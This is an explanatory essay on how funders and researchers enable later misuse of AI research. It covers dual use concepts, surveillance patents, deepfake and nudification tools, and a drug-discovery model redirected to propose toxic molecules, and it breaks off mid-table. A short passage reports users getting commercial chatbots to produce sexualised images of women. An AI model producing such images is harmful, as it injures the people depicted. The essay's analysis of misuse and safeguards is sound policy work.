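# Careless and opportunistic AI research: how funders and researchers can enable later misuse

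## What counts as careless or opportunistic AI research?

In careless and opportunistic AI research, people who mean no harm make it easier for others to cause it. A research group publishes a method, a dataset or a trained model, and a stranger later uses it to defraud, stalk or injure people. The work was careless if the researchers or funders never considered a harmful use they could have foreseen. It was opportunistic if they knew of a serious risk and discounted it for money, credit or some other advantage. These are not established technical terms, and they describe how people made a decision, regardless of whether harm followed.

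### Who pays, who builds and what they release

A funder is anyone whose money decides which research happens, whether a science agency, a military, a company, a philanthropy or an investor. In 1957 the US government paid for nearly two-thirds of the country's research and development. Industry now pays for roughly three-quarters and the federal government for less than a fifth, according to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026). Those figures cover all research, but industry also leads in AI, where it produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, according to the United Nations University. Public money still matters. The think tank CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* credits federal agencies with investing in the early experiments of the 1950s and 1960s. NITRD, the programme that coordinates US federal computing research, includes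 military bodies such as DARPA and the Office of Naval Research.

How other people can use a piece of research depends a lot on the form in which it is released. A paper explains a method, and code lets readers use the method without rebuilding it. Datasets let other people train their own models. Open weights let them do the most. These are a model's learned parameters, published so that anyone can run the model or alter it, often by fine-tuning (further training on new data to change or add abilities). Once the weights are published, the maker has little control over downstream use, meaning any use by people other than those who produced the work. A maker who wants to keep some control can instead offer structured access, which lets people use the model under conditions without handing it over. Structured access is one kind of safeguard (a measure meant to stop misuse), and filtering the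 training data or the model's outputs is another.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) reported that many papers came with source code and that other groups reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks. The largest companies have since become more guarded. UNU notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as training code and dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive systems. But cheap copying continued. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) pointed to Alpaca, a language model whose makers at Stanford advertised how little it cost to reproduce.

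### Dual use and misuse

"Dual use" has two meanings, and people confuse them. In the older sense, a technology is dual use if it has both civilian and military applications. Nuclear physics is the classic example, and during the Cold War the United States and its NATO allies set up export controls to keep such technology from the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). In the broader sense, a technology is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A voice-cloning tool can be dangerous without any military use, while software that schedules ambulances for a field hospital is military but poses little threat.

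Nearly everything is "dual use" in the broad sense. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of kitchen knives, which are used in at least half of knife crimes, though nobody would hold the manufacturers responsible. They suggest also requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. That helps, but AI is still a difficult case. Brundage and colleagues called AI dual use in the same sense as human intelligence, because both can be applied to benign and harmful tasks, and doubted that researchers could simply avoid work that someone might use for harm. One company's chemists showed that a drug-discovery model built to avoid toxic molecules can also be used to find them. So knowing that a piece of AI research is dual use doesn't help much in judging whether anyone behaved badly.

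Misuse, a narrower term, is the deliberate harmful use of a result, dataset or model, whether or not its makers foresaw that use. Because it is deliberate, misuse differs from two other kinds of harm that people often discuss alongside it.

Biologists distinguish accidents from misuse. Biosafety means preventing laboratory accidents, and biosecurity means keeping dangerous materials and information from people who want to do harm. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how US government laboratories reported in 2014 that they had shipped live anthrax in place of inactivated samples. This was a failure of biosafety, whereas the anthrax letters of 2001 were misuse.

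Harm from a biased or faulty system is also different from misuse. Better accuracy would fix a face-recognition program that keeps matching innocent people to photographs of suspects, but it would make the harm worse if a government used the program to pick dissidents out of a crowd. A research group can put years of honest effort into the first problem without noticing the second. The categories sometimes overlap. For example, an engineered virus can leak or someone can copy it, and critics of such work have objected on both grounds. But checking for one kind of harm is no substitute for checking for the other.

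### Where "dual use research of concern" came from

Biologists had to draw these lines before AI researchers did. Early in 2001 a team in Australia reported creating a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice, and the anthrax letters that autumn made the public fear bioterrorism. In 2004 a committee under the biologist Gerald Fink described a "dual use dilemma", in which people can use the same technologies for human betterment and for bioterrorism. The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise it. The board's charter, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, defined dual-use biological research as work "with legitimate scientific purpose" that someone may misuse. The definition included a legitimate purpose from the start, so having one never exempted research from it.

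Almost all life science fits that description too, so the board defined a narrower category, dual use research of concern. It covers research that, "based on current understanding", can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. Federal funding agencies began applying the category in 2012, during a dispute over two teams that had altered a deadly bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Epstein recounts that the agencies gave extra scrutiny to proposals that combined one of 15 listed agents with one of seven listed effects.

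The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has replaced that policy and its successors, and uses a test of risk instead of the lists. It generally doesn't cover in silico research (research done entirely on a computer) unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The prohibition therefore mostly doesn't apply to work on a biological AI model (one trained on biological data, for example to design proteins or predict the properties of a virus), but it would apply to a plan to make a dangerous agent that such a model designed. The older rules didn't cover much AI research either. Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed in 2023 to treat research on large language models as dual use research of concern, but conceded that the usual controls work through government grants, which the main developers hardly need.

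### Four attitudes

Some people who enable misuse want the harm, but most presumably don't. Among those who don't, it helps to distinguish people who never thought about the harm from people who thought about it and went ahead.

| Attitude | Did they consider the harmful use? | Why did they go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | No, though they could have foreseen it | The question never came up |
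| Opportunistic | Yes, and they thought it serious | They stood to gain, and let the gain decide |
| Justified risk-taking | Yes | They weighed it in good faith, took reasonable precautions and accepted what was left |
| Malicious | Yes | They wanted the harm |

Opportunists discount a risk by giving it less weight than they believe it deserves. Someone who honestly concludes that a danger is remote may be wrong, but is not an opportunist. Some researchers fall between carelessness and opportunism because they avoid asking about misuse when the answer might be inconvenient. This looks like carelessness but is closer to opportunism. Researchers whose work causes a harm that nobody could have foreseen belong in none of the four rows.

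Three invented cases show how well the lines hold.

A doctoral student builds a system that recreates a person's voice from a short recording, for patients who are about to lose their voices to illness. She posts the code and weights with her paper, and fraudsters use them to phone elderly people in the voices of their grandchildren. She had never considered this possibility. If she publishes in 2026, this is careless, because Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that imitated voices would open new ways to impersonate people, and anyone in speech research could have known it. If she had done the same thing in 2005, before that warning, it would be doubtful whether she was careless.

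In the second case, a charitable foundation considers paying for software that finds missing children by matching faces across street cameras. Its programme officer warns in a memo that a police state could use the software to track dissidents. The board agrees that the danger is serious, but it acts opportunistically and approves the grant the same week, because a rival foundation is about to announce something similar and the board wants the credit. Suppose instead that the board sends the memo to outside reviewers, who find that commercial products already do most of this. The grant's counterfactual contribution, meaning the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, is therefore small. The board funds the work on condition that the software stays on the charity's own servers. This is justified risk-taking, even if a police state later steals a copy. The first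 board could also have argued that someone else would build the software anyway, and given the rival's plans it might have been right, but it hadn't checked, and it approved the grant to get the credit.

If a security ministry funded the project to find the dissidents, the ministry would be malicious, but its engineers might only be careless. The labels apply to people and their decisions, so several labels can apply within a single project.

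The last case is harder to judge. A university laboratory trains an AI model that designs proteins for new medicines. Its members spend an hour discussing misuse, remove some data on dangerous pathogens and publish the weights. Two of them own shares in a start-up whose investors want the weights published by the end of the quarter. A fair test of whether the group weighed the risk in good faith is to ask if it would have decided the same way without the start-up, but the members themselves may well not know.

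### What outsiders can see, and what was foreseeable

Outsiders often can't distinguish careless, opportunistic and justified research. The foundation could issue the same press release in both versions of its story, and outsiders would need the memo and the board's minutes to tell them apart. Public documents don't help much. Some papers and proposals carry an impact statement, a passage on the work's possible effects on society, but a missing statement may mean that the authors never considered misuse or that they considered it and wrote nothing down. Approval from an institutional review board, the US university committee that protects people who take part in research, covers risks to those participants, not to people later harmed by misuse of the results.

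Even a stated purpose can be hard to interpret. In 2005, scientists published a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. According to Grinbaum and Adomaitis, the scientists added the sentence calling public health the work's fundamental purpose only late in revision. They may have added it as an afterthought for critics, or they may have believed it all along and not thought they needed to say it.

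Outsiders can sometimes determine whether a harm was foreseeable at the time. The U.S. Government policy of 2026 contains a usable standard, although it was written with pathogens in mind. An outcome counts if people with relevant scientific expertise would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. Applied to AI, the standard works reasonably well for the voice-cloning student. However, it doesn't specify whose expertise is relevant, and a fraud investigator is probably better placed than a speech researcher to foresee a fraud. Hindsight also makes it seem obvious, once the harm has happened, that someone should have seen it coming.

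This is a reason to apply the labels cautiously. The bioethicist Williams-Jones complains in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that people already use "dual use" as an accusation of recklessness, which shuts down the conversation. He would rather ask who can notice a risk and act on it. That is fair for individuals, and whether they deserve blame is a separate question. But the distinction between careless and opportunistic research still matters for choosing remedies. A careless researcher may change course after one good question about misuse, whereas an opportunistic one already knows the answer and will change only if the rewards change.

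### The advice of 2018

AI researchers have had explicit advice on this for some years. The report by Brundage and colleagues grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors came from universities, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere. It covered technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and threats ranging from automated hacking to weaponised drones and mass surveillance. It left out accidents and algorithmic bias, which already had a literature. One of its four main recommendations was that researchers should let the risk of misuse influence their research priorities, and should contact people who could do something about harmful applications when these are foreseeable. It suggested that researchers consider the potential applications of different projects before deciding which to work on.

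That puts the check at the beginning, well before publication. The Fink committee gave biologists much the same advice in 2004, reasoning that by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, colleagues have already heard the talks and seen the preliminary results. Brenneis (2025) makes the same argument about AI research in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* and recommends checklists, pre-registration and review by research ethics committees.

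Brundage and colleagues stressed the benefits of open research and warned against citing misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is commercial. They did not say how much weight the risk of misuse should carry against a project's benefits, so a researcher could arguably follow their recommendation either by considering the risk briefly and changing nothing or by dropping the project.

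## How does published research become a tool for harm?

Several groups usually fund, develop or adapt AI research before anyone misuses it. A funder sets a goal. Researchers choose a problem, collect data, and publish a paper and perhaps code. Other developers adapt the code, and a company may build a product that people can use without expertise. Each group supplies something that the person who does the harm would otherwise have had to find or make. The funder and original researchers have the most freedom to choose different work, but they know the least about how others will use their research.

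### From a grant to a harmful use

A transport agency might issue a funding call on passenger movement to find out why its stations get overcrowded. The call would add money, and researchers would learn from it which abilities somebody will pay for. The agency could limit the risk of misuse by asking only for crowd counts.

The winning team then chooses its research problem. Counting passengers would answer the agency's question, but a paper on counting is hard to publish, so the team proposes to recognise the same passenger on different cameras from clothing and gait. The team may make this choice in one afternoon, but it creates most of the project's potential for abuse. The researchers could have picked a method that can't follow individuals, and the agency's reviewers could have asked why the project needed to follow them.

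Next the team films a few thousand students crossing a campus, labels which images show the same person, and publishes the dataset with a benchmark, a standard test on which groups compare their scores. Because the dataset saves other groups months of work and the benchmark gives them a reason to compete, laboratories that have never heard of the transport agency get better at following people between cameras. An institutional review board might look at the project at this point, but it would ask about the students in the footage, not about how others might later use the research.

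The paper shows that the method works and explains how. Conference reviewers could object, but by then a preprint is probably online. The code and weights let people use the method without understanding the paper. A developer then fine-tunes the model for cheap, blurry cameras, which the original handled badly. The people who run a model-hosting website could refuse to host the adapted version.

A security firm adds a search box and a map to the published research and sells subscriptions. Cloud providers, payment companies and export authorities could all obstruct the firm. An interior ministry then buys the product and uses it to follow people home from a demonstration. At that point, only the ministry's own staff, the courts and the firm, which can cancel the subscription, can still stop it.

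Nobody involved before the ministry meant any harm, and the transport agency would probably be horrified. Real cases are messier, since one company may do everything from the research to the product, and some abusers simply use a general-purpose chatbot.

### The misuse chain

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) starts with the person who commits the misuse and describes a "misuse chain" with three stages. First, an actor acquires the capabilities to carry out the misuse. The misuse then causes harm, for example when a forged image spreads on social media. Afterwards, other people respond, for instance by prosecuting the offender or changing the rules. People can intervene at each stage by limiting capabilities, reducing the harm or making the response more effective.

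Everything from the funding call to the security firm's product belongs to the capabilities stage. The ministry also needs capabilities that don't involve AI, such as cameras in the right streets and officers willing to knock on doors, and these are sometimes easier to restrict.

Researchers and funders mostly influence capabilities, and Anderljung and Hazell concede that restricting capabilities often blocks legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. A developer can't tell whether a question about breaking into a computer network comes from a criminal or from the person who defends the network. Measures at the later stages can respond to what somebody actually did, which is partly why societies tend to punish crimes more than they restrict the means of committing them. Exceptions include controls on chemicals that could be made into weapons.

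Almost any restriction also gets in the way of legitimate users, and Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They propose to estimate it by multiplying two ratios, which together come to this:

harm prevented ÷ benefit lost = (total harm from misuse ÷ total benefit from use) × (share of the harm prevented ÷ share of the benefit lost)

Suppose a photo-editing service has 1,000 legitimate uses for every abuse, and one abuse does as much harm as 200 legitimate uses do good. The first ratio, of harm to benefit, is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2, so the service does more good than harm. If a filter stops 90% of the abuses and wrongly blocks 3% of the legitimate uses, the second ratio, of abuses stopped to legitimate uses blocked in percentage terms, is 90 ÷ 3, or 30. The product of the two ratios is 6, so the filter prevents six times as much harm as the benefit it blocks. If it blocked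 30% of legitimate uses, the product would be 0.6 and the filter would do more harm than good.

The figure of 200 is the formula's weak point. People will disagree about how many enjoyable holiday pictures make up for one forged nude, and some will reject the comparison altogether. But the formula does separate the argument about how bad the misuse is from the argument about how well a restriction targets it, which people often confuse.

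Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capabilities deserve more consideration when later measures don't work well enough, when the potential harm is large, or when the restriction barely affects legitimate users. They also think some capabilities shouldn't exist. Their example is DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from people in photographs. It had so little legitimate use that even a very blunt restriction would have almost no downside.

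### Possible, practical and actual misuse

None of this helps much without some idea of how likely the misuse is. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides that question into plausibility, performance and observed use.

To assess plausibility, testers take the attacker's point of view and try to get the system to do the harmful task even once. They can do this before release, so it is the most useful check for someone still deciding whether to publish. A negative result is weak evidence, though, because someone may later find a better way to elicit the ability.

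Performance is how well and how reliably the system does the harmful thing, and at what cost, compared with whatever else the attacker could use. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest possible pandemic pathogens. The resulting paper attracted attention from policymakers, but it hadn't tested whether the chatbot was more useful than a search engine. Follow-up studies that made this comparison had more mixed results.

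Observed use is evidence of whether people actually misuse the research, who they are and how often they do it. This can differ from what people expected. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that if encryption source code became public, the Soviets would break into American networks. The problem that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse. Open weights are the most permissive form of release, and they leave the least evidence of what people do with a model, because outsiders have to rely on journalists, leaked records and databases of reported incidents.

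Goldstein and Sastry designed the framework for general-purpose systems and excluded tools built for one narrow harmful task. A nudification app, for example, needs no plausibility test because it is built to produce nude images. The three questions seem to work well enough for the gait-recognition project, which is narrow but not harmful by design. They also help explain why arguments about publication keep repeating without being settled. Critics of a release often have evidence only of plausibility, while its defenders ask for observed misuse, which can't exist before the release.

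### Surveillance

For computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, there is some systematic evidence about the route from research to application. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, collected papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, along with patents that cited them. *Nature* published the final version in June 2025. It covered more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents, according to the publisher's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*

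The team read 100 of the papers closely, together with 100 patents that cited them, all from the 2010s. It found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. The 2023 version gives a breakdown that adds up to the same totals:

| What the technology analysed | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, for example people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
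| Spaces where people live, work or travel | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of a person, such as preferences or location | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images", "objects" and the like | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The team could not read all 23,000 patents, so it searched the rest by computer for words that indicate surveillance. The number of papers cited in patents containing those words rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

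More than half of that rise comes from a general growth in patenting. In the 2023 version, 664 papers from the 1990s had led to patents of any kind, compared with 2,327 from the 2010s, 3.5 times as many. The share of these papers cited in surveillance patents rose from 50% to 79%, a factor of about 1.6. Multiplying the two factors gives the fivefold rise. The increase in the share is still large, and it is the better evidence that the field's applications shifted towards people.

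The work extended beyond a few specialised laboratories. For 74% of the institutions and 83% of the countries in the 2023 version, most papers that led to patents led to surveillance patents. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the lead researchers works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the institutions that produced the most of this work, and the United States, China and the United Kingdom as the leading countries.

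The close reading also found that many papers and patents counted people as "objects". One patent referred to "objects such as people and vehicles". A paper about classifying objects never mentioned humans in its text, but its first figure listed, in tiny print, categories that included "person" and "person sitting". Myra Cheng, who co-wrote the study, told 404 Media (*How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*) that calling people objects makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people.

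A doctoral student who spends three years improving "object tracking" may never have a reason to ask who will be tracked. But some of this wording is ordinary shorthand, since the same mathematics can track a cyclist and a suitcase, and the word "object" alone doesn't show that anybody meant to hide anything.

The main reason to be careful with these figures is that it took very little for a patent to count. In the 2023 version, a single word from a list of nearly 60 was enough, and the list included "face", "hand", "office", "street" and "recommend". The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. Even so, a patent for controlling a television with hand gestures would count, as would one for a car system that brakes when a pedestrian steps out. Kalluri and colleagues defend a broad definition of surveillance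 as gathering or attending to data that someone can connect to other people, so the figures cover much more than the activities of a secret police force.

A patent also doesn't show that an invention was deployed, since companies patent many things they never build. Inventors and patent examiners cite earlier work for many reasons, including to explain how the new idea differs from it, so a citation doesn't show that the paper caused the invention.

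Some surveillance is also lawful or wanted. Patients' families, for example, may want a camera that detects falls. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that people often use the same algorithms for benign commercial tasks, such as tagging friends in photographs, although progress could also help repressive governments. So Scimex's headline for the release, "Most computer-vision research is for spying on people", goes well beyond the evidence.

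Other gaps lead to undercounting. The database that linked papers to patents found only about 78% of the real links. CSET notes that publication counts in general miss classified work and research that companies keep private. Surveillance firms presumably keep much of their research private.

Kalluri and colleagues argue that nobody can blame their findings on unforeseen dual use by "bad actors", because they recorded the uses that the papers and patents themselves described. This is a strong point about foreseeability, since a researcher whose paper says its method can track pedestrians can't later claim not to have considered tracking people. But it doesn't show that the researcher foresaw persecution. Anderljung and Hazell provide separate evidence of persecution, citing the Chinese government's use of visual recognition and predictive policing against the Uyghur population of Xinjiang.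 Kalluri and colleagues don't connect particular papers to particular abuses there or anywhere else, so their study supports a claim about the direction of the whole field much better than it supports blaming any one laboratory.

### Sexual images made without consent

With synthetic sexual images, the harmful use is public, and more of the path from research to harm is visible. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) date the start of the public history to December 2017, when Reddit users swapped the faces of female celebrities into pornography. Reddit banned their forum in February 2018, when it had more than 90,000 subscribers, and many of them moved to a website of their own.

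The tools of that period were small open-source programs. Many relied on generative adversarial networks, a research technique in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. People trained the programs on public collections of faces and on sexual images, mostly of women. The programs took skill to use and the results were uneven, so a community of volunteers gave users advice. One popular face-swapping program linked to the pornography site for technical support.

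In 2019, DeepNude let people without technical skill make fake nude images. It had more than 95,000 active users, and it couldn't produce nude images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women. Their choice of data for this single purpose is clearer evidence of intent than a general face-swapping program would be.

GitHub, a website where programmers share code, kept a well-known face-swapping project that people could also use for fun and political satire. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) contrasts this with other models that GitHub swiftly removed for breaking its acceptable-use policy after users complained. A host can therefore take down a tool's code, though copies usually survive elsewhere.

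The next big change came from researchers who wanted to generate pictures from written descriptions and had no interest in pornography. Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image step by step, made the results much better. In 2022, OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 through its own service, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights. Artists, architects, animators and teachers found many good uses for these models. But about a month after Stable Diffusion's release, US congresswoman Anna Eshoo asked for an investigation into its misuse.

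In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured what other people had since done with such models. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face, two sites where people share AI models, for versions fine-tuned to depict a particular real person. They found almost 35,000, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of about 2,000 they examined in detail, 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and there was no sign that they had consented.

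For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any images. They judged each model by its name, tags and description, so they can't say how many downloads led to sexual images. Many descriptions did indicate that the model was meant for making them, even though the sites' rules forbade it. The count also leaves out models that people share in private groups, and a model downloaded once can produce any number of pictures.

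The researchers who first worked on adversarial networks, in the mid-2010s, may not have been able to foresee a market in forged nudes. By 2022, after the Reddit forum and DeepNude, nobody who released an open image generator could honestly claim that this harm was unforeseeable. Whether a given company was careless, took a justified risk or was opportunistic depends on what it discussed before the release.

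Some developers tried to reduce the harm. Anderljung and Hazell note that OpenAI removed sexual and violent images from DALL-E 2's training data, and that Stability AI removed explicit material for Stable Diffusion 2.0. But clean data is hard to get. Ding and colleagues report that researchers found pornography, images published without consent and child sexual abuse material in large public datasets that people had treated as general-purpose. Hawkins and colleagues point out that when a model's weights are open, fine-tuning makes it difficult for the developer to prevent deepfakes completely.

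"Nudification" apps and websites let a user upload somebody's photograph, perhaps from a school yearbook, and get back a fake nude within minutes. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, counted more than 38 million visits to the ten most-visited sites of this kind in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU. At least two of these sites sent the photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the label is accurate, these sites used a general research model with open weights to make fake nudes of strangers.

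People can also misuse models whose weights aren't open. In December 2025, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. According to Ding and colleagues, people have also used ChatGPT and Gemini to alter photographs of clothed women to show them in bikinis. The makers of all three chatbots control access to them. That control lets a maker intervene to stop misuse, including after the first complaints, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

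### Who could still stop the images?

Ding and colleagues map 11 kinds of technology that contribute to these images. People use datasets, models and apps to create them, and other sites distribute them. Search engines, app stores, advertising platforms and online communities help people find them. Hosting services and code repositories provide the infrastructure, and payment companies make it possible to profit. The map helps to explain why removing one app or image achieves so little, and it identifies many businesses that could refuse to take part.

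Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned selling, operating or using AI systems in the EU that generate sexually explicit or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

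The EU's ban on AI nudification had changed little on its first day. Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten biggest sites still opened in Germany and Italy. The other, which had apparently gone offline, was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is far too early to judge a law. The sites' handling of consent is more worrying, since most seem to rely on a checkbox or a warning. When Mantzarlis tried ten sites with an artificial photograph of a person who doesn't exist, none refused it because of its content. This doesn't quite test how they treat real victims, and he suggests that regulators may need real photographs, donated for the purpose, to do so.

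It is also unclear how far back along the path from research to harm the ban applies. Shortly before it took effect, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argued in *Targeted and Ignored* that EU rules should also cover the misuse of open-weight models, and that app stores, hosts and payment providers should be required to check whom they serve. They had searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members affected. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members.

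The "one in six" figure covers two different harms. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 were featured on pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside their biography or portrait. These pages invite visitors to undress a named politician, which is harmful even if they host no image. Many other results were leftover search entries for material that may have disappeared or never existed.

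### How much difference did publication make?

All of this shows that research contributed to harm, but not how much harm would have occurred without a particular paper or release, which is the question of counterfactual contribution.

Suppose a group publishes a tool, people commit 100 abuses a year with it, and somebody else would have released an equivalent nine months later. After those nine months, the abuses would have happened in either case. Publication therefore accounts for 100 × 9/12 = 75 abuses, however long the tool stays in use.

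Publication sometimes speeds up a defence as well. Suppose a detection system would prevent 40% of abuses and, without early publication, would be ready in two years. Early publication lets defenders finish it six months sooner. During those six months there are 30 abuses instead of 50, so the total attributable to publication falls from 75 to 55.

The answer depends heavily on assumptions that are easy to overlook:

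| Assumption | Abuses that publication accounts for |
|---|---|
| An equivalent arrives nine months later, and abuse stays at 100 a year | 75 |
| The same, but a defence that prevents 40% of abuses arrives six months sooner | 55 |
| An equivalent arrives nine months later, but abuse grows from 100 in a tool's first year to 200 in its second and 300 in its third | 225 by the end of the third year |
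| Abuse stays at 100 a year, with an even chance that the equivalent takes nine months or five years | about 290 on average |

In the third row, early publication makes the whole growth curve start sooner. There are 600 abuses by the end of three years, compared with 375 if they had started nine months later. In the last row, the unlikely-sounding five-year delay accounts for most of the expected abuses, because it would mean 500 cases. Someone who says "nine months, probably" should therefore also say how far off that estimate could be.

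Estimates of the delay are hard to find. Hawkins and colleagues observed that the creation of deepfake models sped up after August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released an open image model called Flux, although Stable Diffusion had been available for two years. If the older models had already met the demand, Flux shouldn't have made much difference. This suggests that a better tool can add to the abuse even when a worse one is free, but fine-tuning was also getting easier, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

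Goldstein and Sastry's performance stage compares a system with the alternatives that an attacker already has. A new model adds little if an ordinary web search gives the same result, but the comparison should also include cost and convenience. People could forge nude photographs with image-editing software long before 2017, but it took time and skill, and most people who now use nudification apps would probably never have bothered.

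Measuring each paper's effect separately can also understate the harm when several groups publish. If two laboratories publish equivalent tools in the same week, and a third would have followed nine months later, each can truthfully say that its paper made almost no difference, yet together they account for 75 abuses. The calculation can't settle the moral question of whether "someone else would have done it" excuses either laboratory.

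Enforcement that closes one of ten interchangeable nudification sites prevents few abuses if that site's visitors move to the other nine.

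## Do the makers of chemistry and biology models check for misuse?

In 2020 the organisers of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss security conference, asked the American drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a talk on how people could misuse its kind of AI. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* explains that Switzerland started the conference series in 2014 to assess how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. The company's software proposed new molecules for medicines and normally avoided toxic ones, but for the talk its researchers made it favour them.

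In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than the known ones. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company, with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, published a short account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 that left out the details of the method.

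### What the researchers had never considered

The drug-discovery researchers wrote that the idea of misuse had "never previously struck us", in a passage that Ekins later reprinted in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. They were vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but they mostly worked on computers and assumed those concerns were for other people. Even their own projects on Ebola and neurotoxins hadn't made them reconsider. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes their explanation that people in drug discovery "are not trained to consider it", and that machine-learning research doesn't require it either.

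By this account, the company's earlier work was careless, and the harm was foreseeable, since the conference organisers had thought of it first. But the researchers are probably unusual only in having admitted the oversight in print. In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans points out that they learned of the risk only because somebody happened to invite them to a security conference. He wants researchers to be alerted to such risks when a project begins, and he doubts that good intentions or better training will be enough to make that happen.

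The exercise itself should be judged separately, because by then the researchers were thinking mainly about misuse. Urbina and Ekins felt uncomfortable with the results and wondered whether running the program at all had crossed an ethical line, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They decided not to narrow down the list or test anything on it. The Swiss laboratory behind the conference reviewed their paper before they submitted it, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut further details. Publication led to a White House briefing and a call from the FBI, among other things. Even so, Ekins has since asked whether the work should have happened, and he now recommends weighing benefits against risks before starting anything similar. This looks much more like an attempt to take a justified risk than like carelessness,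 whether or not he judged the risk correctly.

### What the exercise did not show

Nobody made any of the molecules, so their toxicity is a prediction. The exercise also gave no evidence on how many of the new ones a chemist could produce, or whether they would work as weapons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, is about right to say that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model but didn't show that the particular structures were toxic.

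In Goldstein and Sastry's framework, this is evidence of plausibility but not of performance, because the researchers didn't compare the software with what an attacker could already use. VX itself dates from the twentieth century. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) complained of an "unreasonable spectre" of AI inventing chemical weapons when the world already has plenty of them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, things that seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought it was too early to regulate such software without better evidence.

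I find these objections convincing as limits on the claim about weapons.

 They don't touch the admission that a company working on neurotoxins had never asked the question.

### Epoch AI's database

In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, collected evidence of how common the omission is beyond the one company that confessed to it. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio commissioned the project. Epoch AI searched academic databases for papers introducing AI models for biology released since September 2024, including models for designing small-molecule drugs, and found about 34,000 candidates. Language models screened the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and extracted details such as each model's training data, safeguards and form of release.

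This left 1,196 models. Epoch AI called 72 of them notable, for example because they came from a prominent group or were heavily cited, and a person checked every detail of those 72. The database also includes frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose systems, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI looked for safeguards, risk assessments and risk-related evaluations. A risk assessment is a formal process before release, such as a documented analysis or a consultation with biosecurity experts. A risk-related evaluation tests whether the model can do something dangerous. A sentence saying that the benefits outweigh the risks did not count as any of these.

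It found documented risk assessments for 2.5% of the models, evaluations for 2.3% and safeguards for 3.2%. Frontier language models account for more than half of each group. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Documented precaution | Frontier language models (about 22) | All other models (about 1,174) |
|---|---|---|
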